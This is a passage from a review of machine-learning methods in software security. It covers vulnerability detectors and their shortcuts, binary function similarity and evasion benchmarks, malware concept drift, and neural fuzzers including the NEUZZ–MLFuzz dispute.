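*PatchCon* (2026) applies the idea to pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. It trains on Linux flaws and tests on 111 pairs from VentiVul, whose flaws became public more than a year after the newest training flaw. Four other detectors classified both versions correctly in 0% to 4.5% of pairs, and PatchCon did better than all four. VentiVul also contains Linux flaws, so this tests transfer to later flaws, not to new projects.

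*Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) introduces MultiVul, a method that trains a model to give consistent results for different representations of the same function. MultiVul scored best with all four language models tested, both when trained on Devign and tested on DiverseVul and the other way round. Different datasets can contain the same project, so the test projects were not necessarily new to the model.

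*Cyber-JEV* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removed any training function connected to the test data by project, CVE number, fixing commit or near-copied code. This left only 197 vulnerable functions and 5,026 safe ones from three standard datasets. Other archives provided 3,357 more vulnerable functions but no safe ones.

Simply combining the two sources made the detector worse. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen vulnerable function higher than a randomly chosen safe one, fell from 0.804 when trained on the small set alone to 0.602 when trained on both. Almost every training function in the archives' style was vulnerable, so the detector had learned to recognise the source. It flagged 94% of 1,924 safe functions from the same archives as vulnerable.

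Cyber-JEV deals with this by comparing functions from the same file. Each group has a vulnerable function, usually its patched version, and up to two functions that the fix did not change. If s₀ is the vulnerable function's score and s₁ to sₘ are the others, the training method minimises

L = −log( e^s₀ / (e^s₀ + e^s₁ + … + e^sₘ) )

Suppose the scores are 2 for the vulnerable function, 1 for the patched one and 0 for two others. The fraction is then 7.39 / 12.11, or 0.61, and the loss is 0.49. If the detector recognises the project's style and adds 3 to all four scores, every term is multiplied by e³ and the fraction stays the same. Recognising the project therefore doesn't lower this loss. A separate loss on the small set of ordinary labelled functions keeps scores comparable between files.

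The groups cut false alarms on the 1,924 safe functions from 94% to 41.5%, which is good evidence that the source had been a shortcut. They improved overall performance less on the main test of 7,270 functions from 57 left-out projects. AUROC was 0.814, which is 0.010 higher than with the small set alone. That gain is smaller than the spread between single training runs of Cyber-JEV, which ranged from 0.795 to 0.820. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Cyber-JEV found 30.1% of the flaws and the simpler detector found 31.4%.

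The clearest improvement was on vulnerable–patched pairs. The table gives how often each detector scored the vulnerable version higher, so guessing would get 50%:

| Training | 271 pairs from the main test | 72 other pairs | 309 other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small labelled set only | 32.8% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Cyber-JEV | 47.6% | 62.5% | 52.4% |
| Cyber-JEV, groups with random labels | 31.7% | 36.1% | 38.2% |
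| Cyber-JEV, groups with only the two versions | 55.7% | 80.6% | 63.1% |

The ordinary detector usually rated the repaired function as more dangerous than the vulnerable one. Cyber-JEV mostly removed that bias, though on the two larger sets it did no better than guessing. The comparison with random labels used the same functions in each group, which shows that the gain came from learning which version was vulnerable.

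Part of the bias probably comes from function length, because fixes tend to add checks, which make functions longer. Ranking functions by length alone put the vulnerable version first in only 16.6% of the 271 pairs. But the bias also appeared in the 51 pairs where the fix did not make the function longer.

When Zhao, Yuan and colleagues doubled the weight of the group comparisons to correct the bias, the result on the 72 pairs rose to 79.2%, but AUROC fell by 0.026. A detector can rank functions fairly well by favouring long, risky-looking code, but a patched function usually remains long and risky-looking.

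### Training a model to reason

Most detectors learn only the final label, which may be another cause of shortcuts. A model that also learns to explain how a flaw would occur might depend less on superficial features. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter language model.

Two larger models analysed each training example up to eight times. The team kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer and wrote extra guidance for weakness types that the larger models often got wrong. They trained the small model on the full analyses and then on summaries of them. For comparison, they trained a second model to give the answer without any analysis. These are the F1 scores:

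| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Python, all weakness types | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| Python, types absent from training | 71.9% | 49.7% |
| C, all weakness types | 73.7% | 78.4% |
| C, types absent from training | 77.6% | 68.3% |
| Java, a language absent from training | 87.0% | 72.7% |

The model without reasoning did better on the full Python and C tests but worse on unfamiliar weakness types, as one would expect if it had learned patterns tied to particular weakness types. The Python result is uncertain because the full Python test had only 142 samples, and only six of its 24 weakness types were new.

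Nie and colleagues removed samples that shared 20 consecutive tokens, but they did not separate the data by project, so samples of a new weakness type could still come from a project in the training data. The Java test also resembled the training data more than the change of language suggests, because all of its samples came from Juliet, a collection of synthetic test programs whose C and C++ programs were part of the training data.

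A separate experiment did test the model on new projects, with the model working as an agent. For each function, it received the code along three routes by which the program could reach it, and it could request other functions by name. This addresses the lack of context that limits function-level detectors. The five test projects, including the web server Nginx and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, were modified versions from a US government competition, and none was in the fine-tuning data.

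The small model had about the same recall as two much larger commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and raised fewer false alarms. It also found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of five popular repositories. Recall was a lenient measure because a flaw counted as found if the model flagged any function that the official fix changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of FreeRDP's 3,347 functions, enough to catch many flaws by chance.

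The small model fell behind mainly on Nginx, where some flaws depended on functions far apart in the code. The commercial models sometimes got these right without receiving the relevant code, and Nie and colleagues suspect that these models had learned about Nginx during training. The experiment did not include the model trained without reasoning, so it cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the agent's extra context.

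### What each method was tested on

| Method | Kept out of training | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | Whole projects within BigVul | Lost 1.9 points of F1, against 12.7 for LineVul, but scored 2.8 points lower | Whether it follows data flow or uses a simpler clue |
| Injected, then real bugs | Whole repositories | Precision rose from 3% to 65%; recall fell from 35% to 14% | Whether it works for security flaws |
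| TitanVul | Functions that also appear in BenchVul | 76.7% accuracy, against 51.9% with BigVul | Accuracy on new projects |
| TitanVul with generated examples | Functions that also appear in BenchVul | Accuracy rose by another 10.7 points | Accuracy on code from outside the generator |
| PatchCon | Flaws made public later | More pairs right than four other detectors | Accuracy on new projects |
| Cyber-JEV | Whole projects and near-copies | Ranked 15 to 29 points more pairs correctly; AUROC rose by 0.010 | Whether it finds more flaws for the same number of false alarms |
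| VulnLLM-R | Some weakness types, and Java | F1 was 9 to 22 points higher than without reasoning | Whether reasoning helps on new projects |
| VulnLLM-R as an agent | Five whole projects | Recall close to that of larger models, with fewer false alarms | How much of this came from reasoning training |

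## Compiled programs and malware

Compilers turn the same source function into many different versions of machine code. Code from a single project can therefore be unfamiliar to a model trained on compiled programs, whereas a model trained on source code has this problem mainly when it is applied to a new project.

### One source function, many binaries

Consider a small helper function and its caller:

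```c
static int is_end(char c) { return c == '\0' || c == '\n'; }

size_t line_length(const char *s) {
    size_t n = 0;
    while (!is_end(s[n])) n++;
    return n;
}
```

Without optimisation, a compiler normally produces two functions, and `line_length` calls `is_end` for every character. An optimising compiler will probably inline `is_end`, which means copying its body into the loop in `line_length`. Because `is_end` is static, no other source file can call it, so the compiler can then delete the separate function. An analyst who searches the compiled program for `is_end` won't find the function, and `line_length` will contain comparisons in place of the call.

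*A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) traces how LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, decides which calls to inline. LLVM estimates a cost for each call and inlines the function if the cost is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 5 when the programmer asks for the smallest possible program, and at 250 for the highest optimisation level. If only one call to a static function remains, LLVM sets the starting cost to −15,000, which makes inlining very likely. Adding a second call elsewhere in the file can therefore change the machine code of a function that nobody edited.

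At the highest standard optimisation level, inlining removed 997 of the 2,070 functions in coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands. Changing the processor alters the code even more, since ARM and Intel chips have different instructions and registers. These changes are close to pure covariate shift, because the code looks different but two versions of one function are still a match.

### How a similarity model finds a match

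Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, describe a typical search. The model turns every function in a large pool into a vector, then ranks the pool by similarity to the query, such as a function with a known flaw. A person then checks the top candidates.

Researchers usually score how high the right function ranks in the search results. Suppose it comes first in one search, fourth in another and nowhere near the top in a third. Recall@1, the share of searches that put the right function first, is 1/3. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the right function's rank. Counting the failed search as zero here, the MRR is (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

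Models usually compare two functions by turning each into a vector and measuring the cosine similarity between the vectors. *CEBin* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a second model that reads both functions together. This model can compare the details of the two functions, but it has to run again for every pair, so CEBin first uses vectors to pick the 50 most likely candidates, then uses the second model to compare each of them with the query. In one test across processors and optimisation levels, with a pool of 10,000 functions, adding the second model raised recall@1 from 47.4% to 87.0%.

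### Programs seen and not seen in training

*Understanding the AI-powered Binary Code Similarity Detection* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 models on functions from 25 open-source programs, compiled at four optimisation levels for three processor types. It tested the models both on the programs used for training and on unseen ones, with 3,000 searches per test, each in a pool of 100,000 functions.

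At first, unseen programs seemed to cause no difficulty. VulSeeker-skip, a model that learns from the graph of a function's code blocks, had an MRR above 99.9% on both seen and unseen programs. But the pools contained exact copies of the queries, so the model only had to match a function with itself. Fu and colleagues then removed these copies. The table gives the MRR for searches within one processor type:

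| Model | Seen programs | Unseen programs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulSeeker-skip | 81.1% | 26.7% | −54.4 |
| Gemini-skip | 79.1% | 29.5% | −49.6 |
| SAFE | 61.4% | 30.8% | −30.5 |
| MGMN | 52.0% | 52.5% | +0.5 |

The paper's summary that unseen programs hardly affect MRR is true only with the copies left in. The table may overstate how much worse the models do on a new program, because the "seen" test drew on the same data as training and the models may have memorised some of the functions.

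MGMN compares the graphs of two functions directly, which may be why its performance did not drop. This explanation is consistent with CEBin, which also gained from comparing functions in pairs. In searches across processors, however, MGMN had an MRR of only 43.1% on unseen programs, and several models that compare vectors did better.

Another common measure hid how hard the searches were. Many of the models had an AUROC of about 0.98 for telling matching pairs of functions from non-matching ones. Yet even with exact copies in the pool, no more than about 46% of any model's top five results were correct. Two functions picked at random usually look nothing alike, whereas a pool of 100,000 is likely to contain several that resemble the query. (A query also has only a few correct answers, so a perfect model would still score below 100%.)

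Many models represent a function as the sum of its code blocks' vectors. Fu and colleagues blame most of the false matches on this method, because different sets of blocks can have similar sums. One model, Gemini, wrongly matched an OpenSSL function of 48 blocks with another of 92.

A fixed cut-off score also could not separate true matches from false ones. When Gemini-skip searched device firmware for one OpenSSL flaw, the seven true matches scored between 0.80 and 0.93. For another flaw, the top ten results all scored above 0.9, but none was vulnerable.

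### Newer models and larger pools

Newer models do much better. Shi and colleagues tested nine tools, with no project in both the training and test data. The table gives recall@1 for a pool of 10,000 functions with one right answer, when the two versions of the function differ in one respect:

| Tool | What it reads | Optimisation level | Compiler | 32-bit or 64-bit | Processor type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
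| jTrans | Assembly instructions | 56.9% | 56.8% | 5.8% | not supported |
| CLAP | Assembly instructions | 83.8% | 81.6% | 25.4% | not supported |
| GMN | Graph | 64.7% | 75.3% | 76.8% | 61.3% |
| HermesSim | Graph | 94.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 93.6% |
| DEJINA | Decompiled code | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 94.4% |

CLAP was trained only on code that varied in optimisation and compiler, and it did badly when register names and ways of addressing memory changed. HermesSim and DEJINA first translate machine code into a more general form, which removes many of those differences.

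These results are very good for projects left out of training, especially compared with those of source-code vulnerability detectors. Models probably transfer more easily on this task because whether two functions share a source depends mostly on the functions themselves, while a vulnerability often depends on a function's callers. The labels are also more reliable, and the tools that Shi and colleagues trained learned from about four million pairs.

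Inlining still makes functions harder to match. When the compiler could inline functions, HermesSim's recall@1 across optimisation levels dropped from 94.6% to 88.3%. In 82% of its failures, the compiler had inlined different functions into the two versions, compared with 33% of all searches. The training data had no inlined functions, so training on inlined code might recover some of this loss. Shi and colleagues doubt it would solve the problem, because inlining patterns vary from function to function.

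Increasing the search pool from 10,000 to 100,000 functions, with every kind of compilation difference allowed, lowered recall@1 from 45.0% to 32.6% for GMN and from 88.5% to 83.0% for HermesSim. HermesSim's failures must be concentrated in a minority of hard searches, many of which already fail in the smaller pool. If each wrong candidate had the same small, independent chance of outranking the right one, its recall@1 would have fallen to 0.885¹⁰, or about 29%.

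Real searches use even larger pools. Shi and colleagues searched 3.68 million functions from 58 firmware images for 54 functions with known flaws. In HermesSim's top 25 results for each query, precision averaged 55.6% and recall 67.8%. Combining its rankings with DEJINA's raised precision to 63.6% and recall to 75.9%.

Even a correct match may not be vulnerable. The researchers found the flaw in only 280 of 500 confirmed matches, because a matching function may come from a patched version or from one that predates the flaw. Among 500 high-ranking functions that came from different source code, they found only one with a similar flaw. These tools can find copies of known code in a new program, but they are almost no help in finding flaws that its own developers introduced.

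### Changing a binary without changing what it does

Ordinary compiler settings produce only some of the possible versions of a function. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied eight kinds of meaning-preserving change to 620 compiled programs, producing 9,565 variants, and tested six similarity models on them.

One group of changes rewrote code in place, for example by swapping registers or replacing an instruction with an equivalent one. (Both `mov rax, 0` and `xor rax, rax` set a register to zero.) Another moved whole blocks of code to different positions in memory while keeping the order in which they run. The table shows how recall, here the share of matching pairs that a model recognised, changed:

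| Model | Code rewritten in place | Blocks moved |
|---|---|---|
| BinShot | 95.3% → 27.1% | 97.2% → 3.6% |
| Genius | 94.3% → 56.4% | 95.2% → 90.7% |
| Gemini | 88.6% → 55.4% | 90.5% → 85.7% |
| SAFE | 78.2% → 50.9% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
| Asm2Vec | 81.9% → 73.3% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| Trex | 90.5% → 83.1% | 89.7% → 86.1% |

BinShot had the highest recall before the changes and the lowest after them. It reads instructions in the order they appear in memory and has no information about which block leads to which. Genius and Gemini use a graph of those links, so moving the blocks hardly affected them.

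The results reversed under control-flow flattening, which restructures a function around a single switch statement. Genius lost 67 points of recall and Gemini lost 61, while BinShot was relatively robust. A model's robustness to one change is therefore a poor guide to its robustness to another, and someone who wants to avoid a match can choose a change that the model handles poorly.

### Malware that changes to avoid detection

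Malware authors have a strong incentive to make such changes. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that malware authors often submit early versions to public scanning services, then alter the code until no scanner detects it. A classifier's accuracy therefore tends to fall over time, an effect researchers call concept drift.

For years, many published tests hid this effect. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) identified two main causes. Researchers often split their samples at random, so a classifier could train on newer relatives of the malware in its test set. Many test sets also contained far too much malware. Estimates put malware at 6% to 19% of Android apps, but one well-known result came from data that was 86% malware.

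Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. All training samples must be older than the test samples, the harmless and malicious apps in each period must have similar dates, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. If the harmless and malicious apps come from different dates, a classifier may learn to recognise an app's age, for instance from its use of a new Android function.

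They applied these conditions to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which about 10% were malware. These are the F1 scores of two established classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid:

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

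The score in the third row is less reassuring than it looks, because with 90% malware, flagging every app would give an F1 of 0.95. The unrealistic share of malware can hide nearly all of the drop in performance caused by drift.

These classifiers are now old, so the numbers do not show how accurate current products are. But drift remains a problem. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

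### Retraining and its alternatives

Saul and colleagues measured drift in Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. They trained a standard classifier on the first month's files, using features such as byte counts and text strings. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. Monthly updates raised its average F1 over the whole period from 0.966 to 0.978.

Those updates need labels for new malware, which are slow to arrive. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable, so a team that retrains every month may be using labels that will later change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) studies retraining only when a separate method detects drift. The most common detection methods track the classifier's error rate, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier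 Representations* (2026) points out that this also requires prompt labels. Methods that look for changes in the files' features can avoid the delay, but such changes do not necessarily make the classifier less accurate.

Trident avoids retraining by examining what a program does in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. An attacker can disguise a file's bytes fairly easily, but malware that steals passwords still has to access them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 13,998 detection rules from reports on the behaviour of 4,307 malicious programs. Trident kept the 8,648 rules that worked properly and matched none of 7,006 harmless programs.

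This check was necessary because Gemini alone flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs in a test on 1,000 reports, although it detected 96.2% of the malware. Trident takes a majority vote between the standard classifier, the rules and Gemini's direct classification of the report. Its F1 was still 0.975 after a year, and its average F1 of 0.982 was slightly higher than that of the classifier with monthly updates.

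This comparison may have the problem that *TESSERACT* describes. The rules came from first-month samples, but Gemini 3 Pro was released years after the malware in the test, so its training data may have covered the later families. A test on malware newer than the language model would show how much of Trident's resistance to drift comes from using behaviour.

### Variants that a team can make in advance

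The developers of a similarity model can produce much of the variation in the programs it will be used on by compiling the same projects in different ways. Shi and colleagues compiled their projects in 320 configurations, and a team can recompile its projects whenever a new compiler comes out.

CEBin's results suggest when this helps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one version on 1,612 projects compiled with a single compiler for one processor type, and another on seven projects compiled with eight compiler versions for six processor types. They then tested both on a separate collection of ten libraries:

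| Fine-tuned on | Recall@1, different optimisation levels | Recall@1, different processors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,612 projects, one processor type | 93.4% | 78.4% |
| Seven projects, six processor types | 90.6% | 88.2% |

Training on more projects helped when both versions of a function were compiled for the same processor, and training on code for more processors helped when they were compiled for different ones. A team can include both kinds of variety in its training data. The scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new code, because both versions of the model were pre-trained on code from all three collections, including the test libraries.

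Compilers also cause some of the variation in malware. Abusabha and colleagues recompiled Mirai and Gafgyt, two malware families with leaked source code, using settings that caused far more inlining than usual. The average accuracy of six classifiers fell from 98% to 77% at detecting malware, and from 87% to 44% at identifying its family. The baseline samples were collected in the wild, so other build differences may account for part of the drop. Defenders could add recompiled samples to their training data, but only for malware whose source code they have.

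Researchers cannot train a model on malware that nobody has written yet. Unlike compiler developers, who do not design new versions to defeat similarity models, malware authors can keep changing a program until the latest classifier misses it. Training on older samples still helps when new malware behaves like them, and Saul and colleagues found that it often does.

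## Fuzzers that train a model for each program

A fuzzer makes its own labels by running the target program, so it can train a model on that program and avoid the problem of unfamiliar programs. The training has to be repeated for each program, which is worthwhile only if the fuzzer finds more than an ordinary one would in the same time.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

The ordinary fuzzer in most of these comparisons is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop). It takes an input from its collection, changes part of it and runs the program on the result. If the changed input triggers an edge that no earlier input triggered, AFL adds it to the collection and later changes it further. Otherwise AFL discards it.

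Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with the letters PNG, and checks the letters one at a time. A fuzzer that guesses all three bytes at once has a 1 in 256³ chance of being right, or about 1 in 17 million. Passing the first check triggers a new edge, so AFL can keep an input whose first byte is correct and then work on the second. If it always changes the byte it needs to match next, it needs about 3 × 256 = 768 attempts on average.

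AFL has no information about which byte is the right one to change, though. In its deterministic stage it applies a fixed list of changes to each input, and in its "havoc" stage it makes random changes at random positions. Most of these attempts trigger nothing new, especially late in a campaign. Learning fuzzers are designed to waste fewer attempts by predicting which bytes matter.

### How NEUZZ trains and uses its network

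*NEUZZ* starts by running AFL for an hour on one processor core, which produced about 2,000 inputs per program in the developers' tests. It records which edges each input triggered. It then drops edges that no input triggered and merges those that always occur together, which typically cuts about 65,000 possible edges to 4,000.

It then trains a small network that takes up to 10 KB of input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each edge. If fᵢ is the output for edge i, and yᵢ is 1 if the input triggered that edge and 0 if it did not, training minimises

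L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log fᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − fᵢ) ]

where n is the number of edges. The loss is low when the network gives high values to the edges that an input triggers and low values to the rest. Training took less than two minutes per program on a graphics processor (GPU).

A real program either takes a jump or does not, so a small change to a byte often has no visible effect. The network's outputs vary smoothly, so NEUZZ can compute the gradient ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, which is how fast the output for edge i changes with byte j. Consider this code:

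```c
int v = in[4] + in[5];
if (v < 100)       parse_short(in);
else if (v == 100) parse_marker(in);   /* contains a flaw */
else               parse_long(in);
```

Suppose AFL has found inputs that reach `parse_short` and `parse_long` but none that reach `parse_marker`. A well-trained network will have large gradients at bytes 4 and 5, because those bytes decide which of the two known branches the program takes. NEUZZ moves the bytes with the largest gradients up and down together, in steps from 1 to 255. If bytes 4 and 5 hold 60 and 20, raising both by 10 makes their sum 100 and reaches the flaw. Replacing one random byte of a 10,000-byte file with a random value would reach it about once in 1.3 million attempts.

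NEUZZ runs a million mutated inputs, keeps those that trigger new edges, and retrains on them together with a selection of the old ones. The new inputs may separate edges that previously always occurred together, so the model's list of outputs can change even during one campaign.

The network as a whole works for only one program because its outputs are specific to that program. Its earlier layers might still be useful for other programs, since they process bytes, and two programs that read the same file format may branch on the same bytes.

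### Carrying inputs and layers to another program

She, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *MTFuzz*, tested this with a network that makes three kinds of prediction. It predicts which edges an input triggers, how close the input comes to the others, and from which function calls the program reaches each edge. The first layers, which all three tasks share, reduce the input to 512 numbers, z₁ to z₅₁₂. MTFuzz scores each byte by its total effect on them:

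S(xⱼ) = Σₖ |∂zₖ/∂xⱼ|

MTFuzz then changes the 1,024 bytes with the highest scores. It computes the scores without the output layers, so it can apply the shared layers from one program to another.

The team used three programs that read ELF files, the usual format for compiled programs on Linux, and two XML parsers. They fuzzed one program (the source) for an hour, then ran a second program (the target) on the resulting inputs without fuzzing it. In a separate test, they fuzzed the target, starting with the source's inputs and shared layers. The table gives the number of new edges triggered in the target:

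| Source → target | Target's own inputs and network | Source's inputs, no fuzzing of target | Source's inputs and shared layers, with fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm → readelf | 5,153 | 2,575 | 3,329 |
| size → readelf | 5,153 | 1,848 | 3,146 |
| readelf → nm | 668 | 112 | 185 |
| size → nm | 668 | 294 | 312 |
| nm → size | 598 | 236 | 328 |
| readelf → size | 598 | 151 | 218 |
| xmlwf → libxml2 | 891 | 298 | 381 |
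| libxml2 → xmlwf | 629 | 304 | 312 |

With nm's inputs and network, readelf reached 65% of the edges that it reached with its own, while nm reached only 28% with readelf's. This may be because nm mainly lists the names in a compiled file, so many of the bytes that affect readelf may not affect nm.

The inputs carried over account for most of the new edges, 2,575 of 3,329 in readelf and 112 of 185 in nm. The shared layers may not account for all the rest, because She et al. fuzzed the target only in the test that used those layers. AFL or a freshly trained network might have found the other 73 edges in nm from the same inputs. The team did not run that comparison, so the benefit of the shared layers is unknown.

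Sharing inputs between programs that read the same format requires no learning, although the source fuzzer affects how useful the inputs are. An hour of AFL on nm produced inputs that triggered only 262 new edges in readelf. The three ELF programs are also an easy case for sharing inputs because they all come from one package, binutils. An ELF file would be little use for fuzzing a database server.

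### Features that mean the same in every program

*MEUZZ* (Chen, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2020) avoids outputs tied to one program. It is a hybrid fuzzer, which combines ordinary fuzzing with concolic execution. A concolic engine follows an input through the program, records the condition at each branch and solves for an input that would take the other branch. It can satisfy conditions that random changes would almost never meet, but it is slow. In a 24-hour test, the engine in QSYM, an earlier hybrid fuzzer, processed only 23.1% of the inputs queued for it.

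MEUZZ trains a model to predict which inputs the engine should process first. Its features include the input's size, the number of comparisons on its path through the program, and the number of branches just off that path that no input has taken. The label is how many further inputs the fuzzer derives from the input within a set period. The simplest model is a weighted sum of the features, and MEUZZ can update the weights in less than a millisecond.

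An untaken branch means the same thing in an image converter and a network tool, so the model can make predictions for either. To test whether those predictions help, the team trained a model on each of eight programs and used it, without updates, to fuzz the other seven. They compared the results with those of a version of MEUZZ that started with random weights and learned during the campaign.

The borrowed models increased coverage in 38 of 56 cases, and by more than 10% in ten of them. Reusing a model on the program it came from increased coverage by 7.1% on average. Almost all the borrowed models helped readelf, the image converters tiff2pdf and tiff2ps, and the JPEG decoder djpeg. Readelf did better with the model from tcpdump, a program that captures and prints network traffic, than with its own. Objdump, libxml and the image tool jasper benefited from only some of the models.

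None of the seven borrowed models helped tcpdump, which accounts for seven of the 18 failures. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because the other programs had produced fewer inputs to learn from and because different features mattered in tcpdump, especially path length and function calls made through pointers. The tcpdump source code uses these calls to choose a handler for each type of packet, and recursive loops to parse the fields.

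The difference in features would be a form of concept shift, since the same feature values would predict different results, but it does not explain why tcpdump's model helped almost every other program. The amount of data may be a better explanation. A model trained on tcpdump had more examples to learn from. So did the version of MEUZZ that learned while fuzzing tcpdump, which would have made that version harder to beat.

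Models trained on other programs could be most useful early in a fuzzing campaign. When MEUZZ started with random weights on objdump, it needed more than nine hours to overtake QSYM, although it finished with 14% more coverage.

### Testing NEUZZ on more programs

NEUZZ's developers reported that it achieved three times as much new edge coverage as ordinary fuzzers on ten programs, and found 60 bugs while AFL found 29. All but one of those bugs were in the five test programs from binutils, so the bug count is weak evidence of how well NEUZZ finds bugs in other kinds of software.

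Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, repeated the comparison on 28 programs. They kept nine of the original ten and added 19 that other fuzzing researchers often used. NEUZZ triggered 10.5% more new edges than AFL on average, but the results for individual programs ranged from 31.2% fewer to 180.5% more. Counting edges with the original developers' method raised the average lead to 35.3%.

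Adding up the published counts separately for the old and new programs gives a clearer picture:

| Programs | AFL | NEUZZ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the original tests | 140,587 | 234,725 | +67% |
| 19 added programs | 426,851 | 392,324 | −8% |
| Added programs without libsass | 227,875 | 229,607 | +1% |

NEUZZ beat AFL on all nine original programs but on only 10 of the 19 added ones. Libsass, a library for processing style sheets, has so many edges that it largely determines the result in the second row. Without it, the two fuzzers were about equal on the added programs.

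NEUZZ trained a new network for every program, so this result cannot be explained by using a network trained on a different program. But its developers chose settings such as network size by testing them on four of the nine programs (readelf, libjpeg, libxml and mupdf). The fuzzer's design may therefore fit those programs, much as a detector can fit its training projects. Program size may also matter. Wu and colleagues found that NEUZZ tended to do better on larger programs. They suggest that in small programs it soon ends up targeting branches where other inputs have already taken the alternative paths.

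They also checked how much the gradients contribute by making a version of NEUZZ that concentrates on the bytes with the smallest gradients. If the network is good at finding important bytes, this version should do very badly. It triggered 20,724 new edges per program on average, compared with 22,395 for the normal version and 20,265 for AFL, and it beat the normal version on five programs. On average, the gradients therefore add only about 1,700 edges per program. Both versions also change the other bytes, though less thoroughly, which limits how much it can matter which bytes they concentrate on.

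More elaborate networks did not help much either. The best of three alternatives raised NEUZZ's coverage by 3.3%, and MTFuzz covered an average of 22,070 edges, slightly fewer than NEUZZ.

AFL's random havoc stage found 2.26 new edges per second, while NEUZZ found 0.26. Wu and colleagues therefore built PreFuzz, which adds a random stage to NEUZZ and avoids edges whose alternatives are already covered. PreFuzz averaged 32,042 edges, 43% more than NEUZZ. NEUZZ with only the random stage added reached 28,636, so about two-thirds of the gain came from an idea borrowed from AFL. But the random stage found new edges faster in PreFuzz than in AFL, which suggests that the gradients gave it better starting points.

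### The MLFuzz dispute

A larger study was less favourable. In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023), Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller tested six fuzzers on 23 programs, with 30 runs of 24 hours for each combination. AFL beat NEUZZ on 20 of the 23. They also built an improved version, Neuzz++, but ordinary fuzzers almost always beat that too. They released their testing platform as MLFuzz, and the study is often known by that name.

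They also measured how well the network in Neuzz++ predicted which edges an input would trigger, using inputs left out of its training. Its F1 ranged from 0.03 to 0.30, which seems to contradict the NEUZZ developers' report of about 95% test accuracy. Both figures could be right if each input triggers only a small share of the edges. If an input triggers 200 of 4,000 edges, for example, a network that predicts none has an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of zero.

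The MTFuzz paper reports an average F1 of about 70% for its own network, even with ordinary training. The network, the programs and possibly the choice of test inputs differed from those used to test Neuzz++, so the low scores for Neuzz++ may not apply to every fuzzer of this type.

The gradients may still be useful even if the network predicts poorly. Wu and colleagues argue that the network only has to identify the bytes that control branches the fuzzer has already seen, and that predicting edges for new inputs matters little. Their reversed-gradient test is more direct evidence, and it shows that the gradients help a little.

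NEUZZ's developers rejected the study's main conclusion. She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, attribute NEUZZ's poor results to mistakes in the MLFuzz study:

- An initialisation bug affected persistent mode, in which a fuzzer runs many inputs in one process to save the time of restarting the program. Faulty initialisation could slow the fuzzer down or corrupt its record of coverage.
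- A program crash occurred during the evaluation, which could end NEUZZ's search early.
- The MLFuzz team collected the training data incorrectly, so the network may have learned from the wrong inputs.
- They also made a mistake in collecting the results, which could leave out edges that NEUZZ had found.
- They did not clean the training data enough. NEUZZ relies on steps such as merging edges that always occur together, without which training may not work well.

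Others can check these specific claims about code and data, and any one of the claimed mistakes could make NEUZZ look worse than it is. After correcting the mistakes, She and colleagues found that NEUZZ outperformed AFL. They reran only four programs, five times each, so the result may not hold across all 23. They also compared NEUZZ only with AFL, so newer ordinary fuzzers might still beat it.

There appears to be no published reply or independent rerun, so the dispute remains unresolved. The dispute does not affect the 2022 results, which came from a different setup that reused the original NEUZZ code. In those results, NEUZZ was modestly ahead of AFL on average, and nearly all of its lead came from programs its developers had already used.

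### How much machine time the comparison takes

The number of runs matters because fuzzing is partly random. In the MTFuzz tests, a variant of AFL called FairFuzz triggered an average of 3,407 new edges in readelf, with a standard deviation of 1,005 between runs. With five runs, the standard error of that average is 1,005/√5, or about 450 edges. Thirty runs would reduce it to about 180.

This precision is expensive. The machine time for the MLFuzz study follows from its design:

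23 programs × 6 fuzzers × 30 runs × 24 hours = 99,360 hours, or 11.3 CPU-years

Three of the six fuzzers train networks. If each also uses a GPU throughout its runs, they need

23 programs × 3 fuzzers × 30 runs × 24 hours = 49,680 hours, or 5.7 GPU-years

These figures are consistent with the team's totals of more than 11 CPU-years and 5.5 GPU-years. Comparing just two fuzzers on one program with 30 runs each takes 1,440 hours, or 60 days on one core. Another team testing whether training helps on its own program could easily use more computing time on the test than on the fuzzing.

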